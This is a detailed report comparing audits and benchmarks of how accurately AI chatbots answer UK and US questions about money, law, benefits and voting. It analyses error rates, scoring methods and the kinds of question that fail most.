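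When asked about a bad builder, Gemini advised the customer to withhold money. Which? advises against this because it can lead to deadlock and might put the customer in breach of contract, which would weaken their position in a later dispute. Gemini's suggestion is closer to bad advice than to a factual error, and whether it is bad depends partly on the contract. Which? also faulted Gemini for not recommending legal advice before going to the small claims court.

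Some answers were risky because of their links. When Which? asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity put links to tax-refund companies next to HMRC's free service. These companies are notorious for high fees, and Which? has seen reports of some submitting fraudulent claims. Which? acknowledged that ordinary search engines also show adverts for similar services. In the 2026 audit, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a company that promised to buy it for cash. Selling this way often means accepting a lower price than on the open market.

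Citing a good source did not guarantee a good answer either. When asked one travel question in 2025, Copilot listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice and relied on other research.

### Where the tools did well, and what the companies replied

The three questions with the highest combined marks in 2026 were about the value of the state pension, ways to pay off debt and how equity release works. Equity release lets older homeowners take money out of their homes. All five tools correctly described its two main types and pointed out the risks. Gemini scored 90 out of 100 for its answer, which opened with clear warnings and used a wide range of sources.

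Many websites explain the answers to these questions, and the answers are much the same for everyone. Wilson pointed out to Rowe that it would be much harder to advise a particular homeowner on which type of equity release to use to pay for an extension, because the answer depends on their age, savings and house value.

The tools were fairly good at asking for missing details. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews asked only about salary at first. When Which? asked how many ISAs a person can invest in, Copilot set out the rules clearly and mentioned an upcoming cut to the allowance, which a tool relying on old information would probably have missed.

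Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the scores, especially since each question was asked only once. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that also found that chatbots give inconsistent financial advice. But inconsistency can lead an audit to understate errors as well as overstate them. If a tool makes a particular mistake in one answer out of 20, an audit that asks the question once will miss it 95% of the time.

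Wilson replied to the companies that if Which? could get these answers, anyone could. Even an error that affects one user in 20 could harm many people when a tool is so popular. He is right that a small sample can prove that an error happens, though it can't show how often.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search enabled. Search might have caught the non-existent savings account, but a lack of search can't explain all of ChatGPT's poor answers in the audit, because some of them did draw on the web. ChatGPT cited American websites for the insurance rule and linked to a Reddit discussion in its answer about council tax reductions. Microsoft replied that Copilot isn't meant to replace professional advice and encouraged people to verify its answers. Perplexity didn't respond.

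### The study that found 57% of answers wrong

On 21 September 2026, Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reported a study in which chatbots got most financial questions wrong. The study appears to be Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), published a week earlier. Saturn's own team ran the test, so the company presumably paid for it.

Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers. More than 750 advice firms use it, and they compete with free chatbots to answer the public's questions. In *The State of AI in Advice*, Saturn's founders describe their aim as wider access to "high-quality, human led advice". Saturn's chief executive used the study's results to call for regulation of AI advice. Saturn designed a strict test and had an interest in doing so, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

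The team put 121 questions to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked each question five times and collected more than 10,000 answers. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. It is unclear whether the models could search the web, which would matter a lot for questions about recent tax changes.

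*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 17 of the models Saturn tested failed 57% of the time on average. Saturn left one model out of this headline figure because its developer had since retired it. The failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

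Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The gap among the free models was wider, from 56% for ChatGPT-5.6 Luna at its best setting to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best model overall, the paid Claude Opus 5 in reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions. Newer models generally beat older ones, as 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026) notes, so these figures are likely to date quickly.

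Saturn counted an answer as wrong unless it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required for that question. This makes the pass rate very sensitive to the number of requirements. As a made-up example, suppose a model gets each required item right 92% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 43% of questions with ten requirements, which matches Saturn's average, and about 12% of questions with 25, which matches the average for the hard questions. A model that gets most things right can therefore fail most questions. An answer with nine of ten required items would fail Saturn's test, but Which? might have given it 18 marks out of 20 for accuracy.

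Saturn's breakdown of the failures, which Randall also reports, is more useful than the total:

- 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline.
- 37.1% were incomplete in some other way.
- 6.1% contained invented rules.
- 2.3% relied on out-of-date rules.

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. If Saturn gave each failed answer a single label, as the figures suggest, invented rules account for 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Out-of-date rules account for about 1.3% of all answers. The real rates could be somewhat higher, since an answer that both invented a rule and missed a deadline might be counted only as an omission, but they would still be far below the 57% of answers that failed.

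One invented rule in 29 answers is still a lot for someone making decisions about a pension. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* lists some serious errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, more than 200 times the £80 bill in the ISA example. Claude also invented a rule that graduates could stop repaying their student loans if they moved abroad, and a graduate who stopped could have ended up with higher monthly repayments. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not damage their credit score.

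Tips for paying off debt were among the best answers in the Which? audit. In Saturn's test, some models recommended paying off the debts with the highest interest first. This is standard advice for someone with several credit cards and a steady income, because it minimises total interest, but it is dangerous for someone behind on rent or council tax. Those debts may carry little or no interest, but not paying them can lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs. A chatbot can therefore do well on a general question about debt and still give harmful advice to the people in the most trouble.

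### Investment advice

Investment questions are harder to mark, because a recommendation can be poor without containing any false statements. Researchers at King's Business School therefore compared the portfolios that language models recommended with those that professional advisers chose. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most models chose portfolios that were more cautious than the advisers'. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, and it could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

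The £42,000 gap is the worst case, and it comes from a small difference in yearly returns. Over 20 years, £100,000 grows to about £265,000 at 5% a year and to about £307,000 at just under 5.8%. Advisers commonly charge a yearly fee about as large as that difference, and the researchers found that fees erased much of the human advisers' advantage. For many investors, the cautious chatbot may not be much worse than the adviser.

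In an American test, the Walter Bradley Center, a research institute, asked four models 12 general finance questions. Newer models have since replaced all four. According to VICE, the best, ChatGPT-4o, scored 5 out of 12, and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. Some mistakes were in basic arithmetic. Grok 3 Beta, for example, added $3,700 and $200 and got $4,900.

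## What do chatbots get wrong about benefits and government schemes?

Answers about benefits should be easier to mark than investment advice, because the government publishes the rules. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that promotes open data, and several American partners released a *benchmark* based on that idea. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, scored the same way for every model. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from GOV.UK, the UK government's website, and tested 11 models.

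### From a web page to a score

The researchers copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving, and gave it to Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 72B. For each question, the model had to make up a person, with details such as age, income and part of the UK, write something that person might ask, and answer it using only the text of the page. The researchers based the style of the questions on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. After cleaning, they had 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, with the answers averaging about 80 words.

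Each tested model then received a question, the made-up person's details and an instruction to give a concise, factual answer based on UK government advice. The models answered from memory, without web search. Scoring took three steps:

1. A small classifier picked out *abstentions*, in which the model declined to answer or said it didn't know. These got no score.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each remaining answer into single claims. "You can apply online, but you must be over 18" would become two claims. The researchers had already split the reference answers into facts in the same way.
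3. Llama 3.1 8B compared each claim with the reference facts and marked it as supported only if they backed it up.

Suppose the reference answer contains 8 facts, and a chatbot makes 12 claims, of which 6 are supported. *Precision* is the share of claims that are supported, so it is 6/12, or 0.5. *Recall* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 6/8, or 0.75. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number:

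F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

An answer can lose marks for saying too little or too much. Without its six unsupported claims, this chatbot's answer would have had a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

### High typical scores and a long tail

The table shows the results for models given no example answers. The researchers asked most of the models 7,355 questions, but asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 only 500. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the reference answer.

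| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Standard deviation | Abstentions | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
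| o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Every model's mean is below its median because a minority of answers scored very low. At least three-quarters of GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.86 or more, yet its mean was 0.81. Its mean and standard deviation are roughly what we would see if 85% of its answers scored 0.95 and 15% scored zero. The same rough calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives about 4% of answers scoring zero.

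All five OpenAI models in the table had a higher median than Claude, but Claude had the highest mean. Someone asking a single question about their benefits should probably care more about the risk of a terrible answer than about the typical score. But a zero means only that no claim matched the reference. Since all five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, have this unusually wide spread, some of the spread could come from how the scoring software handled their answers.

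The models almost never abstained. The highest rate was 1.4%, or 1.6% when the prompt included three example answers. The classifier mistakes about one in 150 valid answers for an abstention, so most of the rates in the table are hard to distinguish from zero.

### How far to trust the scores

The first problem is that a language model wrote the reference answers. Three people reviewed the same 100 question-and-answer pairs, fewer than one in 200 of the total. Of the three sample pairs in Majithia and colleagues' appendix, one is plainly faulty. The made-up user is an employer, but also a girl under 18, who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund and asks how to get the money from HMRC. The reference answer gives a typical wait of three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer provides bank details. Ten days is shorter than three weeks, so it isn't clear what the answer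 means.

One of the example answers similarly misdescribes Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme that helps working parents, as a 20% top-up to what parents pay in. The government adds £2 for every £8 they pay in, which is 25%, so a parent who pays in £800 gets £200, not £160. The researchers showed this answer both to the model that wrote the benchmark and to the models they tested with examples.

Correct answers can also lose marks because the reference answer is incomplete. For example, if the reference gave only £7,500 for Scotland's heat pump grant, a chatbot that correctly added that rural homes can get £1,500 more would be marked as making an unsupported claim, just like one that invented a voucher. The score therefore doesn't show how often chatbots fabricate information.

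Under one-to-one matching, long answers should score badly. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest while making about 17 more claims per answer than the reference. If the reference had 8 facts, Claude would have made about 25 claims. Even if it matched all 8 facts, its precision would be about 0.33 and its F1 about 0.49. For one-to-one matching to produce Claude's actual score, a typical reference answer would need around 57 facts, which is hardly possible in 80 words.

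The judge must therefore have accepted several claims on the strength of one fact, or accepted claims that the reference doesn't contain. Accepting several claims for one fact can be legitimate, since "You must be 18" and "under-18s can't apply" both follow from the same fact. But recall counts supported claims, not the facts they cover, so a chatbot could get full marks for recall by making one point eight ways. Accepting claims that aren't in the reference would be worse for a test of reliability, because a small model might be approving anything that sounds right. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the various steps and found only minor differences between the judge's decisions and those of people, which is some reassurance.

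Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the answers, was also one of the models tested and came third. The researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

The test was easier than ordinary use in at least one way, because the prompt stated which part of the UK the person lived in and pointed each model towards British rules. Josh Wilson found that chatbots gave much better financial answers when he named the country, which suggests that the benchmark understates how often they apply the wrong jurisdiction's rules. The test was harder in another way, because the models had no web search and couldn't check GOV.UK. GOV.UK pages also change, so the reference answers go out of date and a chatbot can lose marks for giving a newer rule.

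The evidence is thin for one finding the Open Data Institute highlighted, that models sometimes get more wrong when researchers make them say less. The researchers showed 11 models three example answers rather than setting a word limit, and six of the models then gave shorter answers on average. Five of those six scored lower, three of them by only about 0.01 and none by as much as 0.05. Across all 11 models, six scored lower with examples and five scored higher. *OpenGovCorpus*, an earlier version of the benchmark with about 7,500 questions, had reported strong gains from examples. These results don't show that asking a chatbot for a short answer makes it less accurate.

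The benchmark was partly meant to show which subjects are most error-prone, but Majithia and colleagues have published results by model rather than by subject. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied most on specialised or less common questions, but gives no figures. Every question has a subject label and most of the data is public, so someone could fairly easily check whether chatbots do worse on Universal Credit than on driving licences. The average would still not reflect what people ask, because the researchers generated nine question-and-answer pairs per page regardless of the page's popularity.

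### Wrong rules for real schemes

In one example from the Open Data Institute, GPT-OSS-20B got two rules wrong about Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Its answer limited claims to guardians of a child who had died, and excluded anyone who received other benefits for the child. The second mistake is close to the reverse of the real rule, which normally requires the claimant to qualify for Child Benefit for the same child.

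Llama 3.1 8B's answer was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. Parents who agree can usually re-register the birth together, so someone following this advice could pay for an unnecessary court case.

Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which has replaced it with its own Best Start Grant. The same model gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form. Charitable trusts file Self Assessment returns, but charitable companies file company tax returns, which have a different deadline.

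The Scottish woman might discover her mistake quickly, because the application form or a refusal letter could point her to the right payment. The carer is worse off, because if they believe GPT-OSS-20B, they won't apply. Like the airline passenger who never claims compensation, they will lose money with no claim on record for an official to correct.

Few people are likely to have received these answers, because all three models are relatively small ones that anyone can download and run, not the ones behind the best-known chatbots. Computer Weekly calls one of them "ChatGPT-OSS-20B", but it is GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model that OpenAI released for download. The mistakes are examples of what can go wrong, and ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini might not give the same answers.

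### Voting rules

Tests of consumer chatbots have looked more closely at elections than at benefits. Voting rules are like benefit rules in that officials set them, they differ between parts of a country, and a mistake about a date can be impossible to correct.

The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, a companion chatbot, on 27 March 2026, six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election. According to Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies. Of the answers, 34.1% contained factual errors (25.3% were partly accurate and 8.75% were entirely wrong). Another 55.6% were fully accurate, and the rest were presumably refusals or other non-answers.

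Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Replika made errors in 56.4% of its answers, ChatGPT in 46.2%, Gemini in 21.8% and Grok in 9%. These percentages fit 78 answers per chatbot better than 75, and the overall figures fit a total of 320. If those counts are right, AI Overviews contributed only eight answers, too few to judge it. Without Replika, which few people would choose for voting advice, the overall error rate would be about 27%.

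Replika produced the worst fabrications. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that it made up a candidate, an expenses scandal and an accusation of nepotism. ChatGPT's worst reported mistake was getting the election date wrong by more than two months, and Gemini misstated a candidate's position on the Scottish assisted dying bill.

Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* notes that Demos also found chatbots giving wrong information about whether voters needed identification. Full Fact's *What photo ID do you need to vote in the UK?* (2024) explains that people voting in person at a UK general election must show photo ID, but voters in the Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections of May 2026 did not need it. A chatbot that told Scottish voters to bring ID had applied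 the general election rule to the Scottish election rather than inventing a rule.

North Lanarkshire Council's *Voter ID at elections* opens with the rule that voters must show ID at some elections, and gives the exception for the Scottish Parliament in the next paragraph. A chatbot that used only the first sentence could mislead its user even if it cited the right page.

Most people who believed the mistake would simply bring a driving licence they didn't need, but someone without photo ID might stay at home instead of voting. Searching for "photo ID to vote" might not correct the mistake, because many of the results would describe general elections, where photo ID is required.

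These questions are no longer unusual. In a survey of 2,005 UK adults for Demos in the week before the May elections, one in five said they had used a chatbot or AI search to find out about the elections, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Robinson puts the figure for 2024 at around 13%.

In a later American study for a non-profit, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI services with questions from real voters. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of the results. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

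The American rate is much lower than the Scottish one, but this doesn't establish that chatbots improved between March and October. The tests used different services, and the Scottish questions also covered candidates and scandals, which are harder than polling dates.

The differences between services were again large. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more dangerous than giving dates that are too early. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

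ChatGPT did badly in the Scottish test and fairly well in the American one. A user can't rely on one test to choose a chatbot for a different country, or even for the same country a few months later.

### Chatbots that governments run

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners illegal advice even though it drew on the city's own web pages. The city launched it in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had said landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. New York bans all three. The city added stronger warnings but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

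These errors were worse than a missing detail because the chatbot told people they could do things the law forbids. Following its answers would also have harmed people who never used it, such as a tenant with a voucher or a waiter who lost tips.

In August 2025, the Malaysian government launched a test version of its MyGOV app with a chatbot that ran on a locally developed model. In *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense*, Wong (2025) describes asking it about two measures the government had just announced, RM100 in aid called SARA and subsidised petrol at RM1.99 a litre. The chatbot replied that both had begun on 1 July 2022, although the petrol price was not due to start until September 2025. It also named the wrong ministers and described a senior civil servant as a famous Filipino actor. Officials switched the chatbot off on the day it launched.

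A new version of the chatbot, with access to government databases, appeared in August 2026. The app had more than 2.9 million users in July, according to Entrepreneur's *Malaysia Tests Agentic AI on MyGOV to Help Complete Government Transactions*. When Wong tested the new chatbot, it correctly retrieved his traffic summonses and his passport's expiry date, but it did much worse on general rules. In *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026), Wong reports that it said Malaysian passports were valid for only five years, although a ten-year passport had become available. The chatbot also said that BUDI, the fuel subsidy programme, didn't cover diesel, when a diesel scheme existed.

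In these answers, the chatbot denied that a real scheme existed rather than inventing a false one. The answers were probably outdated, because Wong describes both schemes as recent announcements. Such denials may also be harder to catch than inventions, because someone told that there is no diesel subsidy has no reason to look for one.

The new version did say when some information was missing. Asked for the cost of renewing a driving licence, it said the fee wasn't in its database and directed Wong to the road transport department. It gave a similar answer about fuel assistance for ride-hailing drivers. It should also have said that it had no information about a diesel scheme, because finding nothing in a database doesn't show that no scheme exists unless the database is complete.

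Britain's GOV.UK Chat uses only government guidance, but it gave mixed results when LITRG, which campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, tested it on tax questions in May 2026.

### Has a chatbot invented a whole benefit?

In the published examples from these tests, chatbots attached false conditions to real government payments, placed them in the wrong country, gave them the wrong start date or denied that they existed. None of the examples shows a chatbot inventing an entire benefit, grant or subsidy. The closest match is the non-existent savings account that ChatGPT recommended to Which?.

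That zero is weak evidence that such inventions are rare. The tests cover only Britain, the United States and Malaysia, so there may well be cases in other countries and languages. The largest test, CitizenQuery-UK, was also unlikely to produce one, because each question started from an official page about a real service. A question such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?" gives a chatbot less opportunity to invent a scheme than "What grants can I get for a new kitchen?", where the best answer might be that there are none. If a model did invent a grant in this test, the judge should have marked the claim as unsupported, the same category it used for true but unnecessary details, so someone would have to read the answer to discover the invention.

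When a chatbot invents a court case, an opposing lawyer can expose it, but nobody has that role when it invents a grant. A person who looks for the grant will probably search briefly, find nothing and give up. Benefits offices might hear about some of these grants, but they have no particular reason to publish what they hear.

False claims about payments also come from scammers and websites, and these shouldn't be counted as chatbot fabrications. Scammers make up grants to collect fees or bank details, sometimes using AI to write the messages. Some websites publish false AI-written articles about benefit changes to attract visitors. In both cases, the person spreading the claim is responsible for it, and the reader may never have asked a chatbot anything. The categories can overlap when a chatbot with web search repeats one of these articles, but the error then comes from a bad source rather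 than the model's own guess.

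## Which kinds of question fail most?

The published failure rates are hard to compare across subjects because the studies counted different things as failures. In Saturn's test, chatbots failed 57% of financial questions. Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers about the Scottish election, and Dewey Square Group judged 13.9% of answers about how to vote in America outdated or inaccurate. Saturn's rate was the highest, but it failed any answer that left out a required figure or deadline. If it had counted only invented and out-of-date rules, its rate would have been about 5%, the lowest of the three.

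The audits also used different questions, models and settings, which can affect results as much as the subject does. The two election tests differ by 20 percentage points, and Saturn's models ranged from 39% to 82% on the same questions.

A fair ranking of law, money and government questions would need one test that treated all three the same way, but researchers tend to build separate tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI progress, lists TaxEval and MortgageTax under finance, and CaseLaw and LegalBench under law. Tests of government questions rarely carry over from one country to another. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) point out in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, that translating a test about American civics into German doesn't make it relevant to German civil servants.

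### Tests that cover several subjects

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on law, scientific research, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then looked for each source and read it. The judge counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true claim with a bad citation also failed.

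The table shows the percentage of claims that failed for some of the models, all from 2025. The coding column instead shows the percentage of whole responses that contained a non-existent package, function or similar invention, so it isn't comparable with the others.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | off | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
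| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

The ranking of subjects depends on the model and on whether search is on. Without search, law questions appear to fail much less often than medical ones. With search, Claude did four points worse on law than on medicine, but this gap means little because the judge disagreed with human markers on about one claim in eight. GPT-5.2 still did better on law, although search didn't improve its law results.

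The choice of questions probably explains much of law's advantage. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams, which test standard rules that textbooks explain in detail. One was whether a witness can testify that, the night before the crime, the defendant had talked about visiting his mother. By contrast, half of the research questions came from papers with 30 citations or fewer. Law might well have come last if the legal questions had been about obscure county court rulings and the research questions about famous papers.

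*HalluHard* has no questions about money or benefits. *AA-Omniscience* comes closer, with 6,000 questions on six subjects, including law and business. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) developed it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. A sample question asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in the 1963 case *Loveless v. Diehl*. Models answer from memory, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

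The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that answers nothing scores zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, rather than among all questions.

The published breakdown of this test compares models only within each subject, so it doesn't show which subject was hardest. At the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the best model for law and GPT-5.1 was the best for business. Even the raw scores would be hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues tried out their questions on existing models to make sure the final set was hard enough, so a subject could look difficult simply because they had removed more of its easy questions.

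The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong and 9% were partly right or unanswered. When it didn't have the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one more than half the time.

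Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gave at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions. But it got no more than about two-thirds of the questions right, because a higher share would have put its net score in the top three. A model that gets fewer questions right but usually declines to answer the others may be the safer choice for someone who needs a tax deadline.

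### Obscure subjects, exact sources and long lists of conditions

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of a question's subject from that of its other features. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they used the same wording to ask about real but obscure items, such as paintings in local galleries, and invented ones. The subject made no clear difference to how often models hallucinated, but the type of item did, because models tended to guess about the obscure items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones.

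This is only indirect evidence about law and money because the experiment covered neither, and it had just 50 questions in each group. But Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern within law, where errors were more common for less prominent cases and lower courts.

If the pattern holds for benefits, chatbots are more likely to give wrong answers about a council's hardship fund than about the state pension. The fund may appear on only one page of the council's website and in a few news stories, which is enough for a model to produce a plausible answer but perhaps not enough to get the amount right.

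Questions that need an exact source are also risky, and web search only partly solves the problem. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. The share of its claims that the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% with search, and stayed that high partly because the models couldn't open many of the papers, which were PDFs. For Claude Opus 4.5, the unsupported share fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

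Law has the same problem. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that in an earlier test of research tools sold to lawyers, Westlaw's AI tool made up a statement in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Automated checkers have trouble with errors like this. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* tested checkers on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. Its best checker reliably found cases that didn't exist but struggled with wrong page references, misquotations and misdescribed content.

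Answers to eligibility questions can also fail by getting one of several conditions wrong. Saturn's failure rate nearly doubled between its easiest questions and its hardest, which combined several tax rules. Its strict marking explains some of this rise, but benefits offices are similarly strict and usually give nothing to an applicant who meets four conditions out of five. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by legal AI agents, has separate categories for these failures, including ignoring an exception and distorting one element of a rule.

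### Changing rules, regional rules and best buys

Evidence that chatbots fail more often on questions about recent rule changes is mixed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave Which? old capital gains tax rates, and the Malaysian government's chatbot missed new schemes. But Copilot also mentioned an upcoming cut to the ISA allowance, and out-of-date rules were rare in Saturn's test. Recent changes may cause errors mainly when older pages still outnumber new ones, but none of these audits tested that directly.

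Chatbots have made some clear errors where rules differ by region, such as directing the Scottish woman to a grant that Scotland has replaced. These individual examples don't show how much the risk rises when a rule varies within a country. Researchers could measure that by asking a chatbot the same question about England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, many times each. If the chatbot mainly gives the English rule, its answers should be right far more often for England than for the other three.

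All five tools in the 2026 Which? audit failed its one question about the best current products. That question is the only evidence for this category, but the problem is probably general, because finding the best account requires a complete and current list rather than one good web page.

### False premises and everyday wording

Models have become good at rejecting some false premises but not others. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, models often declined to answer questions that implied an invented painting or paper existed. But the low-cost models that Demir tested often chose a legal holding when none of those listed was correct, and the 2023 models that Dahl and colleagues tested often accepted a false premise that a judge had dissented.

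One possible explanation is that the paintings and papers were entirely fictitious, whereas the legal questions combined real cases with one false detail. A model may detect an unfamiliar name but miss the wrong judge in a real case because the case itself is familiar. The £25,000 ISA allowance likewise combines a real account with a wrong amount. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so this explanation needs separate testing. If it is right, asking about an imaginary grant by name may be fairly safe, and asking how to claim a real grant for something it has never covered would be riskier.

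Everyday wording is harder to study because it differs from expert wording in several ways at once. Spelling is the easiest of these differences to test. Typing errors generally lowered accuracy in the small experiment by Lou and Shin. They also cite 2023 research in which small changes such as typos cut performance by roughly 20% to 33% across a range of tasks. Newer models may well cope better, since they have improved at almost everything else and most chatbot users have seen them handle bad spelling easily.

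Missing facts are probably a bigger problem than misspelled words. Lou and Shin cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which, 41.1% of the time, models filled in details that the prompt had left out. Prompts with gaps were also twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, so a vague question that worked last month may fail after an update. The study was general and did not test legal questions, but it suggests why leaving out the country matters. A popular chatbot that assumes the user is American will often be right, but it will give British users the wrong insurance rule.

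In *HalluHard*, the failure rate on the subjects that required citations rose in later rounds of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first answer turned up again. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. Someone who doubts an answer may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to ask for more detail.

### The features compared

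In this table, "controlled test" means researchers compared different types of question under the same conditions. "Audit" means researchers found wrong answers using expert review or official rules, but did not vary the feature of the question on its own.

| Feature of the question | Example | Typical error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an exact reference or number | "Which case says my landlord has to fix damp?" | A real source that doesn't support the claim, or a wrong figure | Controlled tests, mostly on case law and research papers |
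| Rule changed recently | "What tax will I pay when I sell my shares?" | Outdated answer | Audits, with mixed results |
| Rule differs by region | "Do I need photo ID to vote?" | Wrong-jurisdiction answer | Single cases found in audits |
| Rare scheme or minor court | "How much does my council's hardship fund pay?" | Wrong detail or fabrication | Controlled tests, on case law, art and research papers |
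| Eligibility depends on several conditions | "Can I claim Carer's Allowance if I work part-time?" | Omission of a decisive condition | Audit, with very strict marking |
| Asks for the best current products | "Which cash ISA pays the most today?" | Old rate or invented product | Single cases, from one audit question |
| Contains a false premise | "How long does the law give me to return shoes that don't fit to the shop?" | Accepting the premise | Controlled tests, with results that depend on the premise |
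| Doesn't name the country | "How long do I have to claim for unfair dismissal?" | Wrong-jurisdiction answer | Audits, and a controlled test of missing details in general |

The premise of the shoes example is false in Britain because shoppers have no general legal right to return something bought in a shop just because it doesn't fit. Many shops accept such returns anyway, which makes the premise easy to believe.

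Real questions often combine several of these features. Someone asking about a hardship fund probably wants an exact amount, may not mention where they live, and has to meet conditions that vary by council. None of these studies measured how much the risk grows when features combine, so counting them gives only a rough guide to the risk.

### Two questions about benefits

Consider two questions that both concern state support.

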